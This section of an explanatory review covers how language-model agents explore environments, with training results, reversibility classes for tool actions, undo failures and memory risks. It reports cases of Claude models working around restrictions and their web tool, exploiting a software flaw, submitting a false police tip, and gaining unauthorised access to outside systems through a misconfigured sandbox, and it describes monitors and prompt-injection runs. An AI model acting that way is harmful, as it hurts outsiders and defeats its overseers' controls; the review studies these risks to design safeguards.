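| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Training on tasks alone cut coverage by about ten points in both models. Notes from the weaker explorers were worse than having no notes. Claude Opus 4.5 found nearly everything without special training in exploration, so the problem may be smaller in today's stronger models.

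### Alternating exploration with tasks

Ye and colleagues then trained the two Qwen models with GRPO, using five task attempts for every exploration attempt. A task attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. An exploration attempt has no task, and its score is its coverage.

This avoids two problems with novelty bonuses. The agent never receives the two rewards in the same attempt, so it gains nothing by walking past a goal to look in another drawer. It also can't keep earning reward from random static, because the list of checkpoints is finite. But somebody has to know in advance what there is to discover, and a real website doesn't come with such a list.

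The trained agent can then follow a procedure called explore-then-act. It explores without a task for a set number of steps, writes a summary of what it found, and receives that summary along with its task. The table shows success rates in per cent, with and without the exploration phase.

| Model and environment | Task training | Task training, explores first | Mixed training | Mixed training, explores first |
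|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 94.4 | 93.2 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 43.9 | 42.6 | 45.8 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TextCraft | 66.8 | 66.5 | 70.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 84.6 | 84.3 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 54.9 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, TextCraft | 82.2 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 89.0 |

Mixed training combined with an initial exploration phase raised the average success rate across the environments from 68.4 to 73.1 per cent for the first model and from 73.9 to 79.5 per cent for the second. Slightly more than half of each gain came from the training alone. The smallest gains could be due to chance, since success rates in a related test had margins of error of about one to two percentage points.

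In failed attempts, agents trained only on tasks repeated an action 63.4 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error, while agents with mixed training repeated one 24.9 per cent of the time and recovered from 20.1 per cent of errors. In one kitchen, the task-trained agent ended its 100 steps repeatedly trying to cool a mug in the fridge without first going to the fridge, while the agent with mixed training finished the task in seven steps.

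The share of information-seeking actions in failed attempts also rose, from 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, although nobody had asked these agents to explore first. A policy keeps this kind of habit once its weights are frozen. The habit helped here and also when the researchers moved objects, changed how containers worked or added decoys. The agents with mixed training coped better with these changes, and those that also explored first lost the least performance.

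Exploration can reduce performance. With five exploration attempts for every task attempt, Qwen3-4B succeeded at 79.5 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, less than with task training alone. An exploration phase of only ten steps made the fixed model worse, because its notes contained too little information to be useful.

The exploration phase itself raised the success rate by a little over two percentage points, or roughly one extra success in 45 tasks. If the agent explored for 100 steps before every task, it would take about 4,500 exploratory actions to gain each extra success. Those actions do no harm in a simulator, and an agent with many tasks in one place could reuse its notes.

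### Finding out by doing

The exploration prompt instructs the agent not to assume what an action does but to "execute it and observe the actual result", and to track which actions are reversible. Outside a simulator these instructions conflict, because an agent that executes an action to learn whether it is reversible cannot undo it if it isn't. For example, an agent in a real email account would learn what "send" does by sending an email.

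The coverage score has the same weakness because it gives credit for valid actions and subtracts nothing for damage. In the email account, it would reward the first deletion as much as the first search. Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring, restricted environments and human oversight for real use, but they did not test these safeguards in their experiments.

Trial and error on real websites has already affected outsiders. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later. The tip was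 marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

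Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence is a different cause from a novelty bonus, so these cases are not evidence that rewarding curiosity produces such actions. They do illustrate the harm an agent can do by trying things on live websites. The false tip went to people who had not agreed to take part in a test, and the developer took months to tell them.

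Anthropic said it was changing its training, and it also cut off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Copies and simulators

A designer could keep the exploration phase but run it on a copy of the live system, and the agent would take only its notes to the live one. Ye and colleagues found that good notes helped even when a different model used them, which supports part of this plan. But they measured task success, not damage, and they did not test notes from a copy on a live system that had since changed.

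Behaviour in a copy may also differ from behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The tests made the models look less safe than they were in use. That error is safer than the reverse, but it still means that tests in a copy don't reliably predict behaviour in use.

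The copy must also be separate from the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. An agent that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to be careful, so the instructions encouraged the models to act as if they were isolated. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

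A monitor can provide a second barrier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A separate review of recent internal evaluations found no cases of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox to reach outside resources, though models did exploit configuration errors.

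### Looking without changing anything

An agent with read-only access can observe its environment but can't change it, so it couldn't learn some of what Ye and colleagues' agents learned. In one bedroom, an agent picked up a book, then failed to take a laptop, and so learned that it could carry only one object, which it couldn't have learned just by looking.

It can also be hard to tell which tools only read. Many agents use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a tool's developer label it as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared such labels with their own ratings. Of 292 tools labeled read-only, they rated 12 as changing something, and 10 of those as irreversible. For example, a database query that begins with a read command can call a function that writes. Their ratings are drafts made with AI assistance, so the 12 disagreements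 may not all be mistakes in the labels.

Reading can also expose information, because a request to an outside website may carry data that the agent has just read. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that treats such requests as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the designer has approved the destination. They applied it to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these runs, an attacker's planted instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action. A rule that required approval only for writing would have paused 18 of those actions to ask a person, and the stricter rule would have paused all 29.

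The stricter rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Its whole advantage came from treating web pages as a way data could leave. The recordings involved deliberate attacks, not exploration, and nobody reran the agents to see what they would do after a refusal.

### Asking before irreversible actions

In a classification published in November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi put each action into one of five classes. The last column gives the share of 536 tools that they placed in each class.

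| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely | 62% |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 6% |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 3% |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 7% |
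| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or make up for it | Never act without explicit permission | 21% |

A message meant for outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it later, because someone may already have read it. By this definition, the murder tip needed explicit permission. Because the class does not measure severity, a very expensive mistake can be R2 while a trivial message is R4.

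Similar ideas appeared earlier. *POLAR* (2026) traces graded measures of reversibility to reinforcement learning agents that learned to predict whether they could reset or recover. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a language model can always discard part of its own context but can reverse only some of its effects on the world. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a snapshot before any destructive action, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems, such as sending an email, which restoring a snapshot can't undo.

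The classification assigns R4 to any unrecognised tool without a trusted label. This rule is the opposite of a novelty bonus and works much like a safe set. An agent would therefore have to ask most often in unfamiliar systems, where it has the most to learn.

The stricter rule could produce many approval requests. In the harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904 in 8,761 actions. At that rate, a 100-step exploration phase would need about 22 approvals. Of the 770 harmless runs that succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request. The recordings can't show whether people would consider each request carefully or start approving everything.

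### When undoing fails

A rule based on reversibility depends on a reliable undo method. Waghmare and Sufi tested several and found that restoring the earlier state can destroy other people's work. When someone edited a different paragraph after the agent had changed a file, restoring the saved copy erased that person's edit in all four tests. Removing only the agent's change kept the later edit, but a person had to decide what to do if both had edited the same line.

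The same thing happened in a database, where deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked just as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed.

Whether an action is reversible can also depend on the software. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text from a more elaborate editor. An agent that recovered plain text in Chromium and noted that closing tabs is reversible would be wrong in Safari. The researchers chose these tests to probe particular claims, so the results do not show how often undoing fails in general.

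People may also disagree about which class a tool belongs in. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the original ones. Of the 73 that differed, 67 placed the tool in a less reversible class. Some differences came from unclear rules, such as whether an automatic notification counts as telling outsiders. The two sets of ratings were not independent, so agreement still needs a proper test.

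### Systems that keep learning

If a deployed system keeps updating its policy and its reward still includes a novelty bonus, the problems seen in training continue after deployment. New users, files and websites keep arriving, so even a count-based bonus may never run out, as in the endless building. Subtracting the bonuses at the end of an episode does not work if the system runs for months without an episode ending, although subtracting each bonus after a fixed delay could still work. A limit on average harm would also allow early violations to affect real users.

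A system with frozen weights can have a similar problem if it keeps notes from one task to the next. Suppose an office agent tries a button in a test account, sees nothing happen and records that the button is harmless. If the same button sends invoices in a live account, the agent could trust its note weeks later and send them by mistake.

Correcting the note would not recall the invoices. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that rollback is their rarest capability, especially for effects outside the system. Most of the systems it covers cannot trace which decisions relied on a record that later proves bad. To repair such mistakes, a designer therefore has to make the agent log, before it acts, which notes it is relying on.
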